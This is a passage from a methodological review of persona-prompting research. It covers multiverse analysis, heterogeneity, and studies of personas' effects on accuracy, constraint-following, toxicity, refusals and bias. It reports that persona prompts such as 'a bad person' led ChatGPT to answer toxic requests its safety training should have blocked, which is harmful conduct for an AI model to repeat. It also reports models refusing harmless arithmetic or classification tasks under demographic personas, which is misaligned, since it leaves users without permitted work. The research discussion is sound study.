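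### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, one team carries out every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Many-analyst studies instead show how far results vary when each team makes its own choices.

Suppose researchers ask a model the same 200 multiple-choice questions under three conditions: with an expert persona, with no added text, and with "You are a helpful assistant". Some of the correct answers appear in the requested format, "Answer: B", and others do not.

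| Prompt | Correct, requested format | Correct, other format | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | 124 | 4 | 62 | 10 |
| No added text | 112 | 18 | 68 | 2 |
| "Helpful assistant" | 120 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

The researchers can accept only the requested format or any readable answer. They can count refusals as wrong or leave them out, and they can use either baseline. Two options for each of three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 estimates of the persona effect, in percentage points:

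| Extraction rule | Refusals | Compared with no added text | Compared with "helpful assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested format only | Count as wrong | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| Requested format only | Leave out | +8.7 | +4.0 |
| Any readable answer | Count as wrong | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Any readable answer | Leave out | +1.7 | 0.0 |

In the first row, for example, the persona scores 124 out of 200 (62%) and the prompt with no added text scores 112 (56%), a gain of six percentage points. The second row excludes the ten refusals from the persona's total, so its score becomes 124 out of 190.

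A paper could truthfully report any of these eight numbers, from a loss of two points to a gain of almost nine. The extraction rule matters most. Averaged over the other choices, switching from the strict rule to the lenient one lowers the estimated effect by 5.5 points. Changing the baseline makes a difference of 2.8 points, and changing the refusal rule 2.4. Most of the apparent gain comes from the persona's tendency to follow the requested format.

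The right choice depends on what the researchers want to know. If a developer's software can only read "Answer: B", the strict rule is appropriate because better formatting is a real benefit. If the researchers want to test whether an expert persona improves the model's knowledge, the lenient rule is better. Leaving out refusals is risky under either rule, because the model may have refused the hardest questions when given the persona. The scores with and without the persona would then cover different sets of questions, much as the exclusions in the professor-priming study left groups that were no longer comparable.

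The eight estimates all rely on the same replies, so they are not independent evidence. If all eight were positive, the same lucky set of questions could be the reason. Their range also does not replace a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 200 questions, 20% of them discordant, this uncertainty gives each estimate a standard error of about three points.

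A multiverse can also mislead if it includes bad options. A weak method adds variation unrelated to the finding, and a researcher who wants a result to look robust can fill the list with options that hardly affect it. Gao and Xiao address this by having one AI agent list the choices and another reject invalid ones before anyone has seen a result. They applied the method to ten published studies in business and economics. For eight of them, the main conclusion kept both its direction and its statistical significance in fewer than half of the valid analyses.

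Those figures depend on which options and significance tests the agents considered valid. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a similar project covering several hundred papers, acknowledges that it ran each paper only once and had a single agent rate the options. Other agents might have produced a different list of options and different results. The models' training data may also have included some of the papers and published criticisms of them.

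A persona study has far fewer choices, so its researchers can list them without an AI agent. They can also rescore saved replies under new rules for extracting answers and handling refusals, but they need to run the model again to add a baseline.

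## Real differences between tasks, models and qualities measured

Chance, wording, selection and scoring can make two persona studies disagree even when the persona has the same effect in both. But some disagreement may be real, because a role could help with one kind of task and hurt with another. A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Psychologists have argued about moderators ever since the priming replications failed, because researchers can attribute almost any null result to an unidentified moderator.

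### The hidden-moderator defence

Stroebe and Strack (2014), in *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, defended priming by arguing that the same procedure can have a different psychological effect on other people or at another time. In 1959, for example, Aronson and Mills made joining a discussion group embarrassing by having female students read obscene words aloud. Stroebe and Strack suspect that today's students might just be amused. An exact repeat would then fail without having tested the effect of embarrassment.

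They applied this reasoning to the corridor experiment. Belgian students some 20 years later may not have associated old people with slow walking, and the French words may have had other associations. Doyen and colleagues had checked that the words brought old people to mind, but not that they brought slowness to mind. In the professor studies, Stroebe and Strack suggested, the quiz questions may have been too hard or too easy for extra motivation to matter. (That objection is weak, since paying people for correct answers did raise their scores.)

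On this view, a failed replication suggests that the effect depends on something that differed between the two studies. For example, Festinger and Carlsmith reported in 1959 that people feel uneasy after publicly contradicting their own beliefs, especially for a small reward. Other researchers needed about a decade to reproduce the finding reliably. They succeeded once they realised that people had to feel free to refuse, and that the lie had to have bad consequences for someone else.

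The defence can excuse any failure, because no two studies are identical and a defender can always find a difference to blame. Stroebe and Strack themselves expected believers to keep citing the successes and doubters the failures. Defenders also tend to question only the replications. Replication Index criticises a later article for listing many ways a replication can go wrong while hardly considering whether selective reporting inflated the original effects. If priming worked only under delicate conditions, the original researchers should often have missed those conditions too. Yet all 49 original reports in the survey by Mac Giolla and colleagues claimed a significant effect.

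Stroebe and Strack also describe a moderator that shows the danger of explaining differences afterwards. A 2004 meta-analysis found larger priming effects outside the United States and Canada. But the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data on a large scale, was first author of 15 of the 20 studies behind the difference. Investigators later identified some of his articles in the meta-analysis as fraudulent. The apparent effect of nationality may therefore have come largely from his work.

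### Did context explain the failures?

In 2016, Van Bavel and colleagues had psychologists rate the context sensitivity of 100 studies that an earlier project had tried to replicate. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's example of a study on whether an advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" reassures African Americans. The answer could easily differ between Alabama in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s, whereas a study of how people see coloured shapes should give similar results in both. Studies rated as more sensitive to context replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.23.

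In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar showed that the correlation between sensitivity to context and replication came from a difference between two fields. Experiments in cognitive psychology replicated 53% of the time, compared with 28% in social and personality psychology, and the raters considered the cognitive experiments much less sensitive to context. Within each field, the correlation was close to zero (−0.04 and −0.08). Inbar compares this to the link between having a beard and being taller, which disappears when men and women are considered separately.

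Context could still be why the two fields differ, but another possible reason is that cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which makes real effects easier to detect. The correlations within the fields, based on only 43 and 57 studies, are too imprecise to rule out a modest link. Inbar's analysis removes most of the evidence for the defence but doesn't refute the defence itself.

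*Many Labs 2*, published in 2018, is a more direct test. It repeated 28 findings, each in about half of 125 samples totalling 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. If local context determined whether an effect appeared, an effect that averaged zero should have appeared in some places and reversed in others, but only one effect with an average near zero varied significantly more than expected by chance. Results also differed little between laboratory and online samples, and between rich Western countries and others.

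This is strong evidence that ordinary differences between groups of participants do not explain the failures. Other moderators could still matter, because all samples followed the same protocol for a given finding. The project could not detect the effect of a condition that the protocol had removed, or of one that had changed everywhere since the original study.

### How to measure heterogeneity

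Statisticians call real differences in an effect between studies heterogeneity. A common test for it starts with the distance of each study's result from the average, measured in that study's standard errors:

Q = sum of ((effect in a study − average effect) / standard error of that study)²

If k studies all have the same true effect, Q will be about k − 1. A much larger Q indicates real differences. The share of the variation that chance does not explain is

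I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The 81% reported for money priming was an I² value. I² rises as studies become more precise, even if the true effects vary by the same amount, so it is a poor measure of how large the differences are. Researchers estimate their size with τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects, which is in the same unit as the effects. In *Many Labs 2*, only one of the 28 findings had a τ above 0.20, the level that indicates moderate heterogeneity.

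In Kim and colleagues' four persona tests, effects ranged from −14.0 points on coin flips to +5.2 on swapped objects. The average, weighted by precision, is almost exactly zero. But Q, which measures variation between results, is about 60, when chance alone would give about 3, and τ, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, is about eight points. Reporting only "no effect on average" would hide how much the persona hurt performance on coin flips.

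Without the coin flips, however, the average is +2.6 points and Q is 2.1, almost exactly what chance would produce. All the evidence of real differences comes from that one puzzle, so the four tests show that the task can matter but not which property of the task is responsible.

### What makes a moderator claim testable

A moderator claim is useful only if it can be shown to be wrong. Researchers should name the condition and predict its effect before they see the results, and they should be able to check for the condition without relying on whether the effect appeared. For professor priming, Stroebe and Strack suggested using a word-recognition task to test whether the prime had made the idea of intelligence easier to access.

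Researchers also have to vary only the condition, or they may repeat the mistake that Inbar found. And they have to test the difference between the two effects directly. A significant gain on legal questions and a non-significant one on medical questions do not show that the persona works better for law, since the two gains could be almost equal.

Testing whether a persona's effect differs between two types of question takes much more data than testing its overall effect. If a study splits its questions equally between the two types, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is twice that of the overall effect. With 20% of questions discordant, detecting an overall gain of two points takes 3,920 questions, as calculated earlier. Detecting a two-point difference between the types takes four times as many, or 15,680.

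### Expert personas and lost accuracy

Language models get most of their factual knowledge from initial training on a huge body of text. Later training teaches them to follow instructions, adopt a suitable style and refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues argue that expert personas improve the abilities learned in later training but interfere with recalling facts, which would explain much of the dispute over personas.

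On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona, such as "You are a mathematician," and to 66.3% with the longest, a description of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words). Luck in the choice of questions can't explain drops this large. The test had 14,042 questions, so even if adding a persona changed whether the model answered correctly on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.4 points.

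Those figures seem to come from Qwen2.5 (7B). The paper's main results cover five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | No persona (%) | Matched expert (%) | Average of 12 personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral (7B) | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7B) | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

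Every model lost accuracy, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. The matched expert personas did about as badly as the average for a group of personas that included a storyteller and a critic. The harm therefore seems to come from adding persona text in general, not from claiming expertise.

In the breakdown by subject, Qwen2.5 was as accurate on science and humanities questions with a matched expert persona as with no persona, to one decimal place. Its whole loss came from social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects, for which the team had no matching experts and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. The main results therefore show no loss from an actual expert persona for this model. However, the separate comparison of persona lengths shows losses in all four subject groups, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

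With a "helpful assistant" persona, Llama 3.1's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the miscellaneous subjects fell by only six points. A model could score as low as 21.8% by choosing the same letter for nearly every question, which the scoring method allows. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, instead of letting the models write an answer, to measure knowledge separately from formatting. But if the persona makes a model more likely to begin with a sentence, the ranking of the four letters may no longer reflect what it knows. Having the models write out their answers would show how much of the loss remains.

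The baseline also matters. Hu and colleagues kept each model's default system prompt in the baseline but replaced it with the persona in the test condition. Deleting the default prompt without adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by 4.4 points, so some of the accuracy it lost with a persona may be due to the missing default prompt.

### Ten questions per category

The evidence for gains in style and format comes from MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories. Each question has two parts, and a judge model scores the replies from 1 to 10. Hu and colleagues report that expert personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information, 0.60 for science and technology, and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

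Each category has ten questions, so one answer can cause a change of this size. Mistral's score on a question about rolling two dice fell from 9 to 1.5 with the mathematician persona, which alone lowers the category average by 0.75 points. The paper gives margins of error for Qwen2.5's coding scores of 0.58 without the persona and 1.0 with it, so the 0.65-point loss is weak evidence of harm.

Agreement between models is better evidence. With matched experts, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 changed in the same direction in seven of the eight categories, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But both models answered the same ten questions per category, with the same persona texts and the same judge, so the pattern may not extend to other questions. Mistral also did worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where the theory predicts gains.

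The theory is also hard to disprove because its categories are flexible. Hu and colleagues list reasoning among the abilities that models acquire in early training, but when reasoning scores rose on MT-Bench, they attributed the gain to better formatting. They treat science questions as a test of knowledge on MMLU and partly as a test of format on MT-Bench. Independent raters could sort the questions before anyone runs the models, much as Van Bavel's raters judged the psychology studies.

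The effect of a persona may depend on how the model was trained. With a matched expert persona, coding scores fell in all three ordinary chat models but rose in both R1 models, which had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In the R1 models, personas from any field tended to raise scores for reasoning, coding and science. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text triggers reasoning habits learned in training and that the role hardly matters. If so, neutral text of the same length should work equally well, but they did not test this.

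To keep the gains and avoid the losses, they built PRISM, a small add-on that teaches a model to imitate its own best persona answers. A gate decides whether to use it for each question. With Qwen2.5, the gate turned it on for about 6% of MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76, a small gain on a test of only 80 questions. The gate has clearly learned to stay off for most exam questions. That is easier than predicting which individual questions a role will help with, which Zheng and colleagues had failed to do.

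### More depth, less clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, by Xiao, Liu and colleagues, is a better test of whether the effect depends on the quality measured, because it scores the same answers for several qualities. It compares prompts with no role, a generic expert role, and a detailed role from a collection of 38. In one version, a program picked the detailed role by its similarity to the question, and in another, a second model chose it from a shortlist.

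| Prompt | Expertise depth (1–5) | Clarity (1–5) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Detailed role, chosen by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.349 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

No role and the best role selection had nearly equal overall averages, but the role selection scored 0.285 points higher on depth and 0.346 lower on clarity. With 1,140 questions, neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

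Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so these roles test more than identity, and their less readable answers are unsurprising. The generic line contained no such request, yet it raised depth by 0.185 points and lowered clarity by 0.180. It is therefore the study's best evidence that a role by itself changes both qualities.

The type of question seemed to matter too. On 850 questions asking for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the best role selection scored 0.027 points higher overall than no role. On 284 questions asking for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, it scored 0.116 points lower. The benefit for advice is tiny, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the two effects differ.

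Roles also did better in medicine and psychology and worse in finance, law, science and technology. Xiao and colleagues suggest that medicine and psychology call for more advice, so the type of question may explain the difference between subjects. They could check this by comparing advice and explanation within each subject, as Inbar compared studies within each field, but they do not report that comparison.

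These results come from one answering model, one judge and synthetic questions. They show how an average can hide opposite changes, but not how common the trade-off is among models.

### Real requests on eight models

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, by Ji, Lee and colleagues, covers more models and compares about 1,340 real user requests with and without their assigned roles. The team added the same one to three formal constraints to both versions of each request, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. A program checked whether each reply met every constraint, and a judge model used a checklist to score other qualities.

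| Model | Met all constraints, no role (%) | Met all constraints, with role (%) | Change (points) | Change in expert depth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4B) | 76.9 | 52.4 | −24.5 | +19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 80.3 | 53.4 | −27.0 | +18.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 80.3 | 53.2 | −27.1 | +19.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 84.5 | 55.6 | −28.9 | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | −20.1 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −17.0 | −0.2 |
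| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | −29.3 | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89.0 | 58.9 | −30.1 | +1.0 |

(The team scored depth from 1 to 5 and converted the change to percentage points, so 20 points is a gain of one on that scale.)

The change in depth varies greatly between models, with a τ of about eight points around an average gain of 12, so a developer can't assume that a new model will show the gain. Size does not explain the differences, at least among the Qwen models, where the gain was nearly the same from 4 to 397 billion parameters. Every model got much worse at following constraints, and this change varies less between models, with a τ between four and five points.

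### Could the design explain the fall?

A loss of 17 to 30 points is surprisingly large for adding a role. GPT-5, for instance, lost only four points on multiple-choice tests when Romanou and colleagues added a persona. The losses are also oddly similar in proportion. In six of the eight models, from the smallest Qwen model to Gemini 3 Flash, the score with a role was between 66% and 68% of the score without one. A shared defect in the prompts would produce this pattern. If the constraints were missing or garbled in a third of the prompts with roles, for example, every model would lose about a third of its successes.

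Other results do not fit that explanation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 74% and 77% of their scores, so a defect that no model could overcome could affect only about a quarter of the prompts. Ji and colleagues also report large drops for required keywords, forbidden words, length limits and fixed endings, but smaller ones for titles and section labels. If constraints had gone missing at random, all of these should have been affected.

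A role may also plausibly conflict with a constraint. One user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and an added constraint banned commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. When given the role of an analyst, it added an introduction and an explanation containing four commas. It also wrote that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, which suggests that it applied the ban only to the pattern. However, longer replies do not explain the overall fall, since adjusting for length hardly changed it.

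Two features of the design leave the size of the fall uncertain. The study had no control persona, so we don't know whether an irrelevant phrase in the same place would have caused a similar fall. The main analysis also covers only tasks that the paper classifies as having medium or high "discrimination", a term it does not define. If the label reflects how much a role changed the answers, selecting these tasks would inflate the effects. Researchers could check both points by adding a phrase such as "as a helpful assistant" to the same requests and analysing every task. They should also inspect a sample of the paired prompts to confirm that the constraints are intact.

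The constraints may also have inflated the gain in depth. The team told the judge to ignore broken constraints, so a reply that exceeded an eight-sentence limit had more room for expert detail and lost no marks for depth. When the team compared only Qwen replies of similar length, the gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 on the five-point scale. Comparing pairs in which both replies met the constraints would test this more directly.

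The depth gain also depends partly on the judge. When four judge models rescored 200 pairs of replies from the largest Qwen model, the gain ranged from 0.05 (Claude Opus 4.8) to 0.37 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). With the original judge, the gain was 0.35 on these pairs but 0.96 on the full set, so the 200 pairs can't be typical.

### Which moderators recur

The quality measured is the moderator with the most support. Xiao and colleagues found that expert depth rose while clarity fell. Ji and colleagues found that expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models they tested, while constraint-following fell. Hu and colleagues also found mixed changes, though their categories are too small to add much evidence. These results fit the earlier explanation of how Xu and colleagues and Vaugrante and colleagues could both be right.

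Results varied by model in both studies that tested more than one. The loss on MMLU ranged from 1.4 to 22.1 points, and the change in depth from nothing to about 20. Nobody has established why. Hu and colleagues suggest that models with more training in following system prompts react more strongly to personas. The three ordinary chat models in their main results fall in that order, but three models would do so by chance one time in six, and these also differ in many other ways.

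More detailed persona text also tends to have larger effects. Qwen2.5 lost the most accuracy on MMLU with the longest personas, and the detailed roles in the study by Xiao and colleagues changed depth and clarity more than the generic line did. But the longer texts contained extra instructions, so neither study separates the effect of length from the effect of content.

Studies disagree about which tasks personas help. Hu and colleagues found that a science persona improved science answers on MT-Bench, while Xiao and colleagues found that science questions went best without a role. Hu and colleagues also conclude that expert personas help models follow a format, but Ji and colleagues found that expert personas made models much worse at this. Ji and colleagues used a far larger sample and an automatic check, but their result cannot be treated as an effect of roles until it is tested against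 the control persona. Running both teams' persona texts on both sets of requests, with the same automatic check, would show whether the tasks or the prompts caused the disagreement.

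## Persona effects on refusals, toxicity and bias

In 2023, two studies reported that a persona could make ChatGPT insult whole nations or decline to do arithmetic. Both effects were far larger than most of the accuracy gains described so far. A large effect in one model may not appear in another, so the question is whether these effects recur across models and wordings.

### ChatGPT as "a bad person"

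Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 90 personas, from "a good person" to Muhammad Ali. They used the system prompt to tell it to speak exactly like the persona, and the user prompt to ask it to say something bad about one of more than 120 subjects, such as a country, a religion or a profession. They asked five times for each combination, scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic tool called Perspective API, and kept the highest score. They also measured how often ChatGPT answered toxic requests instead of declining.

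| Persona | Toxicity | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86 |

Keeping the highest of five toxicity scores tends to raise the results for personas that rarely decline, because more of their replies are scored and any one of them could be extreme. But a second test, which used one reply per prompt, gave similar results. ChatGPT completed 2,000 phrases taken from existing text, and the average toxicity was 0.09 without a persona and 0.42 as "a bad person".

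The persona "a bad person" raised toxicity by 0.51, more than rewording the request did. Averaged over personas, toxicity was 0.13 when the prompt asked for something good and 0.32 when it asked for something toxic, a difference of 0.19.

The "normal person" persona is the closest thing in the study to a control. It hardly changed toxicity, but ChatGPT answered almost three times as many toxic requests with it. Telling ChatGPT to copy someone's style was apparently enough to make it decline less often.

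"A bad person" describes the behaviour that the study then measured, so the result shows that ChatGPT obeyed an instruction to be unpleasant, which its safety training should have prevented. The historical figures are better evidence about the effect of roles, because a name like Richard Nixon (0.35) or Nelson Mandela (0.13) isn't an instruction to insult anyone. Toxicity correlated at 0.7 with how bad a related model judged each persona to be, so ChatGPT seems to have acted on what it had learned about these people.

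### The same personas on Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, translated most of these personas into Chinese and gave them to four models, with prompts about 240 social groups in Chinese society. They divided each persona's toxicity score by the same model's score without a persona. The effect recurred, but its size depended heavily on the model. In DeepSeek-V3, the persona "a nasty person" raised toxicity more than tenfold. In Hunyuan, which declined far more requests, toxicity was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the baseline even with the most hostile personas.

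The largest ratio, more than 40, came from Ernie, but it is inflated by a small denominator, since Ernie's toxicity on neutral and positive prompts was typically below 0.03. A rise from 0.01 to 0.40 is a 40-fold increase but a smaller absolute change than ChatGPT's rise from 0.11 to 0.62.

Liu and colleagues also report that refusals fell as they repeated a prompt up to ten times, from about 30% to below 20% in Qwen. They interpret this as a sign of unstable safeguards. But each request was independent, so earlier attempts could not have affected later ones. The study's main rule counts a prompt as refused only if every attempt was refused. If the same rule applied here, the refusal rate could not rise as attempts were added. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will refuse it ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

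### Reasoning under a demographic persona

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT reasons worse when it takes on a social identity. The study used 19 personas, such as "a religious person" and "a lifelong Democrat", and 24 question sets on subjects including mathematics, law and programming. Each score was an average over three wordings of the instruction, each run three times.

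ChatGPT scored on average 33% lower in relative terms with the persona "a physically-disabled person" than with "an able-bodied person", and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 sets. The persona "a human" made no significant difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the gap.

The paper's claim that 80% of personas showed bias is weaker, because a significant drop on just one set was enough to count a persona as biased. If a single test has a 2.5% chance of a false drop, a persona with no effect would show at least one drop in 24 sets about 45% of the time. The disabled, religious and atheist personas each showed drops on at least 20 sets, which is far too many to be explained by chance.

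Many of the errors were refusals. ChatGPT would reply, for instance, that as a physically disabled person it could not do calculations. Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for personas based on race, gender or politics.

To see whether reasoning had also suffered, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that ChatGPT had attempted as both. They still found gaps, and highlight a 39% relative drop in college mathematics for a Trump supporter compared with an Obama supporter. But that set has only 99 questions, and the comparison is one of 120, so selection probably inflated the figure.

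The wording of the instructions encouraged some of this. One told ChatGPT that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which is nearly a request to guess what such a person can't do. With the most harmful of the three wordings, the disabled persona's average drop grew from 40% to 53%. Telling the model not to refuse or not to stereotype hardly helped, but making the persona "a physically disabled historian" for history questions greatly reduced the gap.

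### Did the effects shrink in newer models?

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on three other models with 12 of the personas, using one prompt wording and one run. With GPT-4 Turbo, five of the 12 personas differed significantly from the "human" persona, but the differences were small. With Llama 2 (70B), ten did significantly worse. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT showed more bias than the June version used in the main study.

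Results from 2025 models are more encouraging. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) gave models personas from different social classes and had them take the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admissions test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were equally accurate whatever the persona's class, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept some differences. The poorer personas came with unstable schooling and test anxiety, so the prompts gave the models plenty of reason to do worse. (Equal scores could also mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a difference.)

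*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found very high agreement among 12 personas on tasks that included labelling hate speech. The models still showed bias despite this small persona effect. Whatever the persona, the words they picked out to justify their labels matched the choices of white annotators better than those of other groups.

None of this repeats the 2023 studies exactly, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either on that year's leading models. The effect of demographic personas on reasoning has probably shrunk in the best models. For toxicity, the closest repeat found that personas still had a large effect in DeepSeek-V3.

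### The "Safety Monitor"

Developers would like personas to have the opposite effect and make models refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues report that their "Safety Monitor" persona raised Qwen2.5's refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

They used only 79 of those prompts, and refusals rose by 14, from 42 to 56. If the persona turned 20 answers into refusals and six refusals into answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 30 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The baseline of 53.2% matches the refusal rate with an empty system prompt, but with Qwen's default prompt the model already refused 55.7%.

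The paper's main results cover two more benchmarks of at least 400 prompts each. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the three ordinary chat models refused.

| Model | Benchmark | Default prompt | Matched persona | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | HarmBench | 62.0 | 66.8 | 62.3 |
| | JailbreakBench | 55.7 | 69.6 | 53.2 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 63.2 | 65.6 | 62.8 |
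| Mistral (7B) | HarmBench | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| | JailbreakBench | 68.4 | 68.4 | 65.2 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.6 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | HarmBench | 66.5 | 79.0 | 68.8 |
| | JailbreakBench | 19.0 | 29.1 | 17.7 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 73.2 | 77.8 | 72.8 |

The matched persona raised refusals in eight of nine cases and left them unchanged in the other. The typical gain was under five points, so the 17.7-point figure is exceptional. These results are still better evidence than the same paper's accuracy results, where matched experts did no better than the average persona. Here the average persona stayed within about three points of the baseline (last column), so the content of the safety persona must have mattered.

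That content is mostly instructions. The longest version tells the model to evaluate each request for risks, explain why a harmful one is a problem and keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". A developer could write all of this without mentioning a safety monitor. The shortest version, "You are a safety monitor", gained 8.9 points on JailbreakBench, or seven prompts, but even this label names a task, which makes it more like an instruction than a persona such as "You are a mathematician".

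Researchers would have to test the same instructions without the role to find out whether it adds anything. Hu and colleagues did not, and no other team appears to have published that comparison for this persona. Until someone does, the result supports telling a model what to refuse, whether or not the instructions assign it a role.

The persona had no effect on the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They refused between 0% and 0.5% of harmful requests under every prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on R1's output erased the models' earlier safety training, leaving nothing for a persona to strengthen.

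Two features of the scoring could also have contributed. The team cut off replies after 256 tokens, when a reasoning model may still be thinking and not yet have produced a refusal. Unless otherwise noted, each model also judged its own replies, so a model that was bad at recognising refusals would have recorded none. Allowing longer replies and using an independent judge would settle this with little extra work.

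### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all three safety benchmarks. A safety persona therefore also needs a test on harmless requests, which Hu and colleagues did not report. The longest version of their persona includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary refusals, but nobody checked whether the model followed it.

Even a small increase in refusals of harmless requests could outweigh the benefit of refusing more harmful ones. Suppose 100 of an application's 10,000 requests are harmful. A persona that raises the refusal rate by 18 percentage points for harmful requests and 1 point for harmless ones would block 18 more harmful requests, but also 99 more harmless ones.

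Demographic personas can certainly cause such refusals. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 of them on 16 open-weight models and three harmless classification tasks. Refusals were most common when the task was to rate how offensive a text was:

| Model | Refused with a persona (%) | Increase over no persona (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 87.4 | 12.4 |
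| Llama 3 (8B) | 23.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen1.5 (32B) | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Llama 2 refused most often, but it would also have refused about 75% of those requests without a persona. The Qwen and Gemma models refused almost only when given a persona. Refusals almost disappeared in later Llama and Qwen models, falling to 0.1% for Llama 3.2 (3B) and none for Qwen2.5 (32B). Later Gemma models refused more than the first generation, which had hardly refused at all. The newest models tested date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether the problem persists today.

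Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects, because the choice of model and task mattered more. They rank the wording of the prompt last, but it looks unimportant because they average over many models that never refuse. In their own data, wording could be decisive. Gemma 2 (9B) refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that left the form of the answer open, but hardly ever refused when the prompt demanded a label. The open prompts made up a third of all prompts, so they account for the model's entire average refusal rate of 13.2%. Qwen1.5 (32B) showed the same pattern.

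The study's prompts also asked, for example, how a Black person would classify a text, rather than assigning the model that identity. A model may reasonably decline to speak for a whole group, and might have answered if told "You are a Black person".

### Same meaning, different refusal rate

Luz de Araujo and Roth used "You are" prompts and found that refusal rates differed even between similar labels. Gemma (7B) refused 28.7% of prompts when given the persona "black person" and 3.0% when given "african american person". On attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused three times as often as a "homosexual person" as it did as a "gay person". It refused to answer as the politician Jörg Haider 98% of the time and as Rosa Luxemburg 23% of the time, although the reason it gave, that it could not speak for a real person, applied equally to both.

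Refusals may still follow a pattern despite the arbitrary effects of wording. "Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five of the seven models, averaging 9.0%, compared with 4.3% for "white person", the next highest. But given a gap of 26 points between near-synonyms, a result from a single label is weak evidence.

Refusals can also be mistaken for a loss of ability. Luz de Araujo and Roth's scoring program appears to have recorded option A when it could not find an answer in a multiple-choice reply. If so, it would mark a refusal wrong about three times in four.

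Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, and a persona makes it refuse 30% of them at random. If refusals are recorded as answer A, which is correct a quarter of the time, the model would score 49% from its real answers and 7.5% from its refusals, or 56.5% in total. The persona would seem to have lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, although the model knew just as much as before. Reporting refusals separately, as Gupta and colleagues did, prevents this mistake.

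### A lower bias score with more errors

A bias score can mislead in a similar way. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured bias with BBQ, in which many questions can't be answered from the information given. One says that Maria and Paul often go to the gym together and asks who is weak, and the correct answer is that we don't know. The bias score compares how often a model's other answers follow and contradict stereotypes. It is zero if they do both equally often, so a model that guesses on these questions can still score zero.

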